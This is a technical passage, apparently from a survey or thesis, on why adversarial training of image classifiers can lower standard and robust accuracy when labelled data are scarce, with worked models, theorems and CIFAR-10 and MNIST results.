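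To separate the two kinds of cost, write $e^n_{\mathrm{std}}$ and $e^n_{\mathrm{rob}}$ for the standard errors that standard and adversarial training reach with $n$ labelled images, and $e^\infty_{\mathrm{std}}$ and $e^\infty_{\mathrm{rob}}$ for the errors they would reach with unlimited data. Then

$$e^n_{\mathrm{rob}} - e^n_{\mathrm{std}} = \underbrace{\big(e^\infty_{\mathrm{rob}} - e^\infty_{\mathrm{std}}\big)}_{\text{cost with infinite data}} + \underbrace{\big(e^n_{\mathrm{rob}} - e^\infty_{\mathrm{rob}}\big) - \big(e^n_{\mathrm{std}} - e^\infty_{\mathrm{std}}\big)}_{\text{cost from finite data}}.$$

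The accuracy loss that remains with infinite data includes the effects of both the weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues and Nakkiran's overly simple classifiers, since more examples fix neither problem. The finite-data accuracy loss is the difference between how much adversarial training and standard training each suffer from having only $n$ labels.

On CIFAR-10, most of the accuracy lost to robustness seems to come from finite data. RobustBench lists two models with the same network design, one trained with 100 million synthetic images and the other with 50 million from a better image generator. The second has higher standard accuracy (93.25% against 88.74%) and higher robust accuracy (70.69% against 66.10%). Better images raised both accuracies by more than four points, so the first model had not reached the limit set by the classes themselves. A smaller loss may remain even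 with infinite data, and it could grow as robust accuracy rises from 74% towards 90%, a range no model has yet reached.

The accuracy loss that remains with infinite data is the same at 40 labels as at 50,000, so it can't explain why the total loss would be greatest when labels are scarce. Only the finite-data part of the loss varies with $n$, and it need not be positive. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, and the loss appeared only as they added more images. Explaining a loss that is greatest with few labels therefore requires showing why fitting perturbed copies of a few images can make a classifier misclassify others.

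## Why ordinary error can rise when perturbed examples are fitted

Adversarial training can reduce a network's accuracy on new images without reducing it on the training images. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) give CIFAR-10 figures of 95.2% standard accuracy on new images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Both networks classified 100% of the training images correctly, and the adversarially trained one still did so when those images were attacked.

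The network could fit both the images and their perturbed copies, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, so the higher ordinary error is unlikely to come from too simple a network or stalled training. Many functions classify all the training images correctly, and adversarial training finds one that does worse on new images. However, perfect training accuracy doesn't show whether the drop in ordinary accuracy would persist with unlimited data, because a large network can memorise 50,000 images.

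Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images up to all 50,000, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the training set grew. A follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), gives figures for the full data set, with perturbed and unperturbed images weighted equally. Standard accuracy was 94.63% with standard training, 94.15% with adversarial training at a budget of 1/255, and 92.69% at 2/255. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate that the gap would disappear with enough data. This is a guess about data sets nobody has trained on, based on budgets at most half the usual size and mostly two runs per subset, but it fits the explanation that the higher error comes from having too few examples.

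### The staircase

Gradient descent on a neural network can end at many different solutions, and the rise in ordinary error might depend on which one it reaches. To rule this out, Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a convex problem, which has no separate local minima where the search could get stuck. It is a regression problem, so the model predicts a number instead of a class.

The input is a single number $x$. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie a small distance $\epsilon$ to either side of one. The true output is the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase with a flat step centred on each whole number. Moving $x$ by $\epsilon$ from a whole number leaves the true output unchanged, so the perturbations are consistent and the staircase is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The straight line $f(x) = x$ matches the staircase at the whole numbers.

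The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Standard training picks the curve that minimises

$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \int f''(t)^2\,dt,$$

where the second term penalises bending. Given a few whole-number examples, it finds the straight line, which doesn't bend at all. The line is right at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, and wrong by only $\epsilon$ at the rare points beside them. Adversarial training replaces each squared error by the largest of the three at $x_i - \epsilon$, $x_i$ and $x_i + \epsilon$. This pushes the curve to be flat around every whole number in the training set. Everywhere else, the bending penalty alone determines its course.

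Suppose the training examples cover steps 0 to 4 of a ten-step staircase, and the curve has to be exactly flat along each of those steps. The curve leaves step 4 with zero slope and, because any bend would be penalised, stays at a height of 4 from there on. At $x = 9$ it predicts 4, a squared error of 25, while the straight line correctly predicts 9. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large. In a family of staircases where almost all examples come from the lower half, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of steps, the error of standard training tends to zero. But the error of the curve that fits the flat steps grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

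In 2019 simulations with noisy outputs, adversarial training on 40 examples produced a staircase that generalised poorly, while standard training produced a nearly straight line with low error. With 25,000 examples, the training set contained every whole number. The adversarially trained curve was then close to the true staircase and had lower error than the standard one, because it also fitted the rare points beside the whole numbers. The experimenters chose the best bending penalty for each method separately at each sample size, so poor tuning doesn't explain the difference.

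With few examples, training on randomly chosen perturbations raised ordinary error about as much as training on worst-case ones, so the worst-case search isn't essential to the harm. One perturbed point can raise the error sharply. In the 2020 paper's example, a model is fitted to steps 0 to 4, and adding a single point halfway between two whole numbers, near the upper end of the data, makes the curve continue in a different direction. Adding another whole-number point changes nothing, because the line already passes through it. The example also suggests a remedy, robust self-training, in which the standard model labels the missing steps.

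### A correct example that makes the estimate worse

The smallest version of the problem in the 2020 paper has three features. The target is a weighted sum of the features, with true weights $(1, 0, 1)$. The only training example is the input $(0, 0, 1)$, whose target is 1. Fitting this example fixes the third weight at 1 and gives no information about the other two.

Infinitely many sets of weights fit this example, just as many networks fit the CIFAR-10 training set, so some further preference determines which one is chosen. Raghunathan and colleagues study the minimum-norm estimate, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit. It sets the first two weights to $(0, 0)$.

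Adding the input $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct target, 1, means the first two weights must sum to 1. The smallest such pair is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which moves the first weight towards its true value of 1 but the second away from its true value of 0.

Standard error here means the average squared error on unperturbed inputs. If the features have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the first two directions, it equals

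$$\lambda_1 (w_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda_2 (w_2 - 0)^2.$$

| Estimate of the first two weights | Error with variances 1 and 9 | Error with variances 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), without the extra example | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), with the extra example | 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

With variances of 1 and 9, a correctly labelled example raises the error from 1 to 2.5. The estimate improves in a direction where inputs vary little and gets worse in one where they vary a lot. With equal variances, the same example halves the error. In general, for positive true weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ in these two directions, the error rises exactly when

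$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

The condition also covers a second weight of zero, as here, and then reduces to $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$.

The extra input has the same target as the training example, so it counts as a consistent perturbation of it, though a large one. An imperceptible perturbation would shift the estimate just as far, as long as the model fits its examples exactly. For any $t$, the input $(t, t, 1-t)$ also has target 1, and fitting it exactly requires $t(w_1 + w_2) + (1 - t) = 1$. The first two weights must therefore again sum to 1 for any nonzero $t$, however small.

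### When extra examples are safe

The general result, Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper, splits the part of the true weights that the standard estimate misses into two perpendicular pieces. The piece $v$ is what the extra examples reveal, and $w$ is what remains hidden after fitting them. If $L$ is the standard error and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features, then

$$L(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}}) - L(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{aug}}) = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v,$$

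where $\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}}$ is the estimate from the original examples and $\hat\theta_{\mathrm{aug}}$ the estimate with the extra ones. The first term is the benefit of learning $v$ and is never negative. The second can be negative, when fitting the extra examples increases the error in directions that matter more. In the three-feature example, $v = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $w = (0.5, -0.5)$. With variances of 1 and 9, the benefit is 2.5 and the second term is $-4$, for a net change of $-1.5$, which is the rise from 1 to 2.5.

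The theorem yields several conditions under which extra examples cannot raise the standard error:

- All features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The second term is then zero, because $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular.
- The original and extra examples together determine every weight, which leaves $w = 0$. The staircase comes close to this case once the training set covers every step.
- There is one extra example, and what it adds lies along a single principal direction of the data (an eigenvector of $\Sigma$). The input $(1, 0, 0)$ would reveal the first weight without disturbing the second.
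- The missing part of the true weights lies along a principal direction, and the largest variance is at most twice the smallest. No single extra example can then do harm.

All but the second of these conditions describe a match between the preference built into training and the distribution of the data. The minimum norm gives errors in all weights equal importance, whereas standard error scales them by the variance of the data in each direction. In the spline problem, the high-variance directions are slow waves across the whole range of $x$, and the low-variance ones are rapid wiggles. Fitting the flat part of a step means fitting wiggles, and the curve that does this with the least bending has a less accurate overall slope.

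A large rise in error also requires a complicated true function. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the squared norm of the true weights must exceed that of the standard estimate by an amount that grows with the rise in error. The staircase example meets this condition because the true function bends at every step, while the standard fit is straight. The researchers also construct an example for estimates that minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the effect isn't limited to estimates that minimise the sum of squares.

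### Cases in which adversarial training helps

Adversarial training can reduce ordinary error when the true function is simple. Raghunathan and colleagues flattened the staircase so that the true output was zero everywhere, and kept the noise in the training targets. With a few noisy points, standard training tends to fit a line with the wrong slope. Adversarial training favours flatness around each point, so its curve is closer to the true function, and it had the lower error at every sample size. This advantage disappears without noise, because both methods then find the right answer from one example. On the sloped staircase, adversarial training can increase the error even when the targets have no noise.

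On MNIST, as on the flat staircase, adversarial training gave a lower standard error than standard training. This held for subsets from 120 images to the full 60,000, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The advantage was largest with the fewest images, and both methods converged to the same small error as the data grew. Tsipras and colleagues, however, reported that adversarial training on the full dataset reduced standard accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37% at the same budget. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute that drop to unfinished training. When they set the starting weights differently, adversarial training converged faster and the drop disappeared without any loss of robust accuracy, while standard training was unaffected. At least some reported trade-offs may therefore be failures of optimisation, so training accuracy should be checked before a trade-off is attributed to the data.

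Even on CIFAR-10, training on some perturbations does not reduce standard accuracy. In the 2020 paper, standard training gave 94.6% standard accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image gave 95.0%, and training on one random rotation and shift gave 95.1%.

Linear regression shows how perturbation can simplify a model. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) restates a classical result that adding equal random noise to every feature is equivalent to penalising large weights. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, analyse worst-case perturbations when the features are independent with equal variance and the targets are noisy. In this setting, adversarial training lowers standard error when there are more weights than examples and raises it when examples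 are plentiful. Even with unlimited data, the best compromise between standard and robust error is to shrink all the true weights by the same factor. Shrinking helps cancel noise when data are scarce but only adds error when they are abundant.

This is the reverse of the staircase example, where scarce data made adversarial training worse. The equal variances satisfy the first of the safe conditions above, so the mechanism that raises error in the three-feature example is absent. The late-stage rise in error is also specific to regression, because shrinking every weight of a linear classifier by the same factor does not change any of its classifications when its threshold is zero.

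### Whether more data closes the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that a large enough training set need not remove the loss of ordinary accuracy, although the staircase implies that it does. Their data has two equally common classes, and each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. The classifier is linear, with each weight between $-W$ and $W$. Its loss is $-y\langle w, x\rangle$, which keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident.

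For each feature, let $u$ be the average of $yx$ over the training examples, an estimate of $\mu$. Standard training maximises $wu$, so it sets the weight $w$ to $W$ or $-W$ according to the sign of $u$. Adversarial training maximises $wu - \epsilon|w|$, because the attacker can always subtract $\epsilon|w|$. It chooses the same weight as standard training if $|u| > \epsilon$ and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

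If the budget $\epsilon$ is below $\mu$, the gap between the two methods first grows and then shrinks to zero as examples are added. With very few examples, $u$ is so noisy that its size usually exceeds $\epsilon$, and both methods choose the same weight, often a wrong one. With more examples, $u$ gets closer to $\mu$ but still often falls between 0 and $\epsilon$, where adversarial training discards a useful feature. With enough data, $u$ stays above $\epsilon$ and both methods choose the same weight again. For one feature with $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$, $W = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.9$, the expected gap in loss is 0.03 with one example, 0.39 with 25, 0.31 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,600. The gap keeps growing for longer when the data are noisier or the budget is closer to $\mu$.

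If the budget exceeds $\mu$, $u$ eventually stays below $\epsilon$ and adversarial training permanently discards the feature. The gap then grows with every added example. Chen and colleagues find the same two regimes for features that take only two values. Their formula for the robust weight wrongly reverses the weight when $|u| < \epsilon$, even though a weight of zero gives a better worst-case result. For normally distributed features, this error doubles the gap at every sample size but doesn't affect when the gap grows or shrinks.

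The error matters more in a companion paper, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, where Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) use the same formula to study the standard loss of the adversarially trained classifier itself. They report that more data always reduces this loss under a weak adversary and eventually increases it under a strong one. Under an adversary of intermediate strength, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added. With the correct weight of zero, the intermediate regime disappears from this model, and the loss falls with every added example whenever the budget is below $\mu$. The harm from more data remains when the budget exceeds $\mu$.

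Their simulations don't rely on the formula, and some do show a middle regime. With classification error as the loss and $\mu = \sigma = 1$, adding data lowered error for small budgets, raised and then lowered it for budgets between 0.7 and 1, and raised it for budgets above 1. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the classes, error was already rising at a budget of 0.7.

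A second model in that paper shows how an extra example can raise ordinary error under a strong adversary. Positive examples lie at height $\mu$ above a horizontal axis and negative ones directly below them at $-\mu$. With no data, the classifier uses the axis as its boundary and makes no errors. If the perturbation budget exceeds $2\mu$, the perturbed copies of a positive example reach below the negative point underneath it. Fitting them pushes the boundary below that point, so the classifier mislabels it. Each newly seen location adds another such error.

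Raghunathan and colleagues reply that perturbations in the strong regime are large enough to change the true target, so they aren't consistent. In the weak regime, Chen and colleagues' gap closes with unlimited data, as the staircase predicts. But one data set can contain some features whose mean is above the perturbation budget and others whose mean is below it. In Chen and colleagues' theorem, the permanent gap is a sum over the features below the budget, however strong the others are. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example are also below the budget. More data removes the loss that Raghunathan and colleagues describe, but not the loss caused by features below the budget or the loss that Kumano found for features with unequal noise.

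Neither of the papers on growing data sets reports experiments with deep networks. Chen and colleagues also give a regression example in which adversarial training does far better when there is very little data. With one training example, whose input is drawn from a normal distribution, the standard estimate of the slope is $y/x$. This can become very large when $x$ is near zero, and its expected error is infinite. The adversarial estimate has finite expected error, but its advantage shrinks as the data set grows.

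### From splines to deep networks

Raghunathan and colleagues' theorem concerns squared error, but a classifier only has to get the sign or the largest score right. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* notes that classification can be significantly easier than regression for this reason. In the three-feature example, adding the extra example can still raise classification error, but the variances have to be more unequal than for squared error. Suppose all features are normally distributed, the third has variance 1, and the class is the sign of the target. With variances of 1 and 9 in the first two directions, adding the extra example raises classification error from 25% to 31%. With equal variances, it lowers the error to 17%. Classification error rises only when the second variance exceeds 4, whereas squared error rises once it exceeds 3.

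A harder problem is that the theorem assumes fixed features and a known norm. A deep network learns its features during training, and adversarial training may change which ones it learns. Nobody has a formula for which perfect fit gradient descent will select, so the safe conditions can't be checked for a real network. Some theory does cover networks that learn their features. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on standard error after adversarial training by bounding the chance that noise in an image outweighs its signal, but an upper bound can't establish that adversarial training does worse than standard training.

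*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) provides the closest parallel to the staircase in deep networks. It separates typical images from atypical ones, which look unlike the rest of their class. Including more atypical images in adversarial training made networks worse on typical test images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, including all of them lowered standard accuracy on typical images by about 7%. As in the staircase, fitting the neighbourhoods of rare points worsened predictions where a simpler function would have done well.

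CIFAR-100 also has one of the largest gaps in standard accuracy between standard and adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks lose an average of 17.47 points there compared with standard networks of the same design. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class instead of 5,000. This shortage of examples could explain the larger loss, but so could the greater difficulty of telling a hundred classes apart.

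The most direct evidence, the shrinking gap on CIFAR-10 subsets, conflicts with an earlier experiment. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped a little on small CIFAR-10 subsets and hurt on large ones, so their gap grew with the data. The two experiments used different networks, and the gap could grow for reasons unrelated to the staircase if a network cannot easily fit perturbed copies of a large data set. Both results could also be parts of one curve, like that of Chen and colleagues, in which the gap starts small, peaks and then declines. Neither team tested where the gap would peak.

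The smallest subset in Raghunathan and colleagues' curves has 1,250 images, or 125 per class, while common label budgets in semi-supervised learning start at four per class. They left out much smaller subsets because test accuracy there was only 20 to 50%, but they mention that with 100 images, ten per class, the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate on unmodified images. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports cases in which adversarial training lowers robust accuracy when images are few. The staircase explains how a correctly labelled perturbed image can raise standard error, but on CIFAR-10 the evidence that this increase grows as labels become scarcer goes down only to 125 labels per class.

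## Why robust accuracy needs more data and can fall without it

Adversarial training aims to raise robust accuracy, so some loss of standard accuracy may be acceptable. With few labels, however, the gain in robustness can be small, because a training set large enough for high standard accuracy may be far too small for high robust accuracy. Against some attacks, adversarial training on a small set even produces a less robust classifier than standard training does.

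### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, with $d$ features. Each example is drawn from

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d},$$

so the classes are two round clouds of points centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The learner doesn't know $\theta$ and has to estimate it from $n$ labelled examples. The natural estimate $w$ is the average of $yx$ over those examples, and the classifier predicts the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, the sum of the features weighted by $w$.

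Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 6$. After training on one example, each weight is the right value plus noise six times as large, so 43% of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier is still about 99.7% accurate, because the errors in the weights largely cancel when it adds up 10,000 features.

Against an attacker, they don't cancel. As in Chen and colleagues' model, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. A weight that consists mostly of noise helps the attacker as much as an equally large correct one. If $a_n$ is the average absolute weight after $n$ examples, then approximately

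$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,(1 - \epsilon a_n)}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives standard accuracy. For a budget of 0.5, half the distance from a class mean to zero in each feature, the formula gives:

| Labelled examples | Average absolute weight | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
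|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 | 99.7% | Below 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.72 | Above 99.99% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.35 | Above 99.99% | 99.9% |

With unlimited data, the average absolute weight falls to 1, and the classifier is almost perfectly accurate and robust. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict in the limit, unlike in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, and the difficulty here comes entirely from having too few training examples.

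The number of examples needed for robustness grows with the number of features, $d$. One example is enough for standard accuracy if $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level, the average absolute weight is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is small, and the attack succeeds unless $\epsilon$ times this weight is below 1. So $n$ must be of order $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is also enough for robust accuracy when $\epsilon$ is below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$.

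### Why a better training method would not help

A cleverer method than averaging might need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues rule out any large improvement. If the entries of $\theta$ are themselves random, with a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$, then every learning method has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$ whenever

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

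for constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. A robust error of one half is no better than giving every input the same class. Up to the logarithm, this matches the number of examples with which averaging succeeds.

In the proof, the learner's best guess of $\theta$ after $n$ examples is a vector $\bar z$. Given those examples, the learner expects new positive examples to be normally distributed around $\bar z$ and new negative ones around $-\bar z$. With few noisy examples, every entry of $\bar z$ is small. If all of them are below $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, given what the learner can infer from the examples, so it cannot separate them. The attacker removes only the part of the signal that can be learned from the examples, and the same perturbation for each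 class works against every classifier trained on them.

The bound's constants limit its practical use. In the 10,000-feature example, with random entries for $\theta$, the exact form of the bound is practically zero even for one training example, so it rules nothing out. With 100,000 features and the noise raised in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, the bound gives a robust error of at least 49.6% for one example but is again useless for two. The theorem shows how the data requirement grows in very high dimensions, but it can't predict how many labels a CIFAR-10 classifier needs.

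The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One example again gives high standard accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, as in Nakkiran's construction, needs only one example to be robust for any budget below 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to their MNIST networks, the networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colours take many intermediate values.

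### Robust accuracy on image subsets

To test the prediction on images, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on nested, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and test budget, they reported the best result over several training budgets and, on SVHN, network sizes. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, because standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

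On the full CIFAR-10 training set, their network fitted nearly all the attacked training images but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Its standard accuracy was about 87%, so most of the generalisation gap was in robustness. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

Later results partly support this. Training on added synthetic images has raised the RobustBench record, but robust accuracy without them has also risen well above that of Mądry and colleagues, so training set size wasn't the only limit. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) still describes the gap between robust training error and robust test error as a persistent challenge.

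In these experiments, the largest training budget gave the best robust accuracy for almost every test budget. Adversarial training was therefore still the best way to make classifiers robust to ordinary pixel perturbations, even though scarce data limited how well it worked. In the two-cloud model, unlabelled examples can supply much of the missing data, because the shape of the clouds doesn't depend on labels.

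### Robust overfitting

A limited training set also affects when training should stop. In standard training, a network usually keeps improving on test images, or at least gets no worse, long after it has fitted the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training instead leads to what they call robust overfitting, where after a certain point robust error keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images.

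On CIFAR-10, they trained a wide network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and reduced the size of the parameter updates tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction and then climbed to 51.4% by the end. The same pattern appeared on other data sets:

| Data set and budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Standard error at those two points |
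|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of an already published network, and its final errors varied a lot from epoch to epoch. On the other three data sets, standard error fell slightly while robust error rose. On CIFAR-10, robust error rose by eight points, which an experimenter who tracked only standard accuracy would have missed. The share of CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one grew from about 29% to 38%.

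The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch with the lowest error on held-out images. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images held out, Rice and colleagues obtained a robust test error of 46.9% from a smaller network, almost the same as the 46.7% they got by choosing the best epoch on the test set. Early stopping can thus recover nearly all of the lost robust accuracy. It also affects earlier comparisons between methods. The published robust error of 43.4% for TRADES depended on early stopping, and ordinary adversarial training reached 42.3% when it was also stopped early and tested with the same network design and attack.

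Other standard remedies did no better than early stopping. At the end of training, the smaller network had a robust error of 55.2% with a penalty on large weights, 49.1% when trained on blends of pairs of images, and 48.8% when trained on images with a random patch blanked out. Larger networks had lower robust error but still overfitted. Only more data clearly improved on early stopping. With robust self-training on the 500,000 extra images from Carmon and colleagues, the best epoch had a robust error of 40.2%. The error then varied so much between epochs that the average at the end of training was 47.1%, so early stopping was still necessary.

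All these figures come from large labelled training sets. A budget of 40 or 250 labels is too small to hold out 1,000 labelled images, and a handful of held-out images gives too noisy an estimate to choose an epoch reliably. With 20 held-out images and a true robust accuracy of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is larger than the whole effect on CIFAR-10. Choosing the epoch with a large labelled validation set uses more labels than the stated budget.

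Researchers are still studying why robustness declines while standard accuracy holds steady. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the decline to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. A wheel helps to distinguish a lorry from a bird or a ship, but it also raises the network's score for "car", which the loss penalises when the label puts all its weight on "lorry". Shared features still reduce the loss early in training, but later the network can reduce it further only by abandoning them for features specific to one class, even though the shared ones help with new images.

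They measured how similar the features behind the network's scores for different classes were. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose until epoch 108 of 200, when robust accuracy peaked, and was lower by the end of training. Overfitting was milder at a budget of 2/255 than at 8/255. It was also milder when a teacher network supplied soft labels that spread some probability over related classes. Earlier work had found that such labels raised robust accuracy from 41% to 48%. These results fit their explanation, but soft labels also change other things, including how strongly the network memorises individual images, so the evidence doesn't isolate shared features as the cause.

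More and colleagues prove a different result about models that fit noisy targets. Suppose the noise has variance 0.25, which is the lowest squared error any model can reach on new data. If a model fits the training targets exactly and its output changes by at most 0.2 within the perturbation budget, its robust training error is at most 0.04, so its robust test error must be at least 0.21 higher. But the same reasoning gives a gap of 0.25 with no perturbation at all, so noise alone doesn't explain why overfitting should harm robustness but not standard accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging the network's weights only partly reduce.

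### When adversarial training makes a classifier less robust

The two-cloud model compares standard accuracy with robust accuracy. Robust accuracy could need more data even if adversarial training were always worth doing. But in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang show that with few examples, adversarial training can give lower robust accuracy than standard training.

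Their result concerns directed attacks, which use their perturbation budget to remove information about the true class, for example by covering part of an object, blurring it or putting it in shadow. The perturbation is visible but consistent, since a person can still recognise the object. Formally, an attack is directed if, for any classifier with low standard error, its worst perturbation is close to the worst perturbation for the true classification rule. The usual pixel attack doesn't have this property, because it can exploit any irrelevant pattern a particular network has learned.

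In their model, one feature carries the signal and the rest are noise:

$$x_1 = y\,\frac{r}{2}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The classes are a distance $r$ apart in the first feature, $x_1$, and the attacker can change only that feature, by less than $r/2$. Classifying by the sign of $x_1$ is therefore perfectly accurate and robust. The learner is the linear classifier that separates the training examples with the widest margin, which is the one that gradient descent on the usual loss converges to.

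With fewer examples than noise features, the learner can also separate the training examples by their noise. The noise values of any two examples are far apart in high dimensions, so some combination of noise features happens to be positive for every training example of one class and negative for every one of the other. Call the margin of the best such combination $\tilde\gamma$. It is roughly $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$, so it is large when examples are few. The widest overall margin uses both sources, with weights in the ratio

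$$\text{signal} : \text{noise} = \frac{r}{2} : \tilde\gamma.$$

Adversarial training with budget $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$ moves every training example towards the boundary by $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$ in the first feature and leaves the noise alone. The classifier then fits data in which the signal is weaker, and the ratio becomes

$$\text{signal} : \text{noise} = \Big(\frac{r}{2} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}\Big) : \tilde\gamma.$$

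The adversarially trained classifier relies less on the feature that the attacker can change, as intended. But the only other thing it can rely on is noise, which is unrelated to the class of a new example.

The theorem gives the resulting robust error. For $n < d - 1$ and a test budget $\epsilon_{\mathrm{te}}$ below $r/2$,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2 - \epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}}{\tilde\varphi}\right), \qquad \tilde\varphi = \frac{\tilde\gamma}{r/2 - \epsilon_{\mathrm{te}}}.$$

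The quantity $\tilde\varphi$ depends on the random draw of training examples but not on the training budget $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$, so every increase in $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$ raises robust error. The theorem also gives upper and lower bounds on $\tilde\varphi$ that hold with high probability, around a central value of $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}\,/\,(r/2 - \epsilon_{\mathrm{te}})$.

Take 1,000 features, a class separation of 12 and a test budget of 4. With 50 examples, the central value is $\sqrt{999/50}/2 \approx 2.24$. Standard training then has a robust error of $\Phi(-6/2.24)$, or about 0.4%, while training at a budget of 4 gives $\Phi(-2/2.24)$, or about 18.5%. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

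| Training examples | Robust error, standard training | Robust error, training at budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 39% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 29% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 18.5% |
| 500 | Almost 0 | 0.2% |

These are approximations. For 50 examples, the theorem's bounds at 95% confidence are 0.005% to 2% for standard training and 10% to 25% for adversarial training, so the two ranges are still well apart. Adversarial training does the most harm at intermediate sizes, since with very few examples standard training hasn't learned the signal either. With 500 examples the harm has almost vanished, though in this model adversarial training never becomes better than standard training while $n$ is below $d - 1$.

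In the 50-example case, the adversarially trained classifier has a standard error of only about 0.4%, so nearly all of its 18.5% robust error comes from inputs that it classifies correctly until they are attacked. This differs from the explanation Clarysse and colleagues give for the harm, in which a rise in standard error outweighs a fall in susceptibility. The appendix to their paper describes both regimes. Reducing the weight on the signal makes a classifier more susceptible when it is close to the true rule, and less susceptible only when it is far from that rule.

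### Masks, lighting and motion blur

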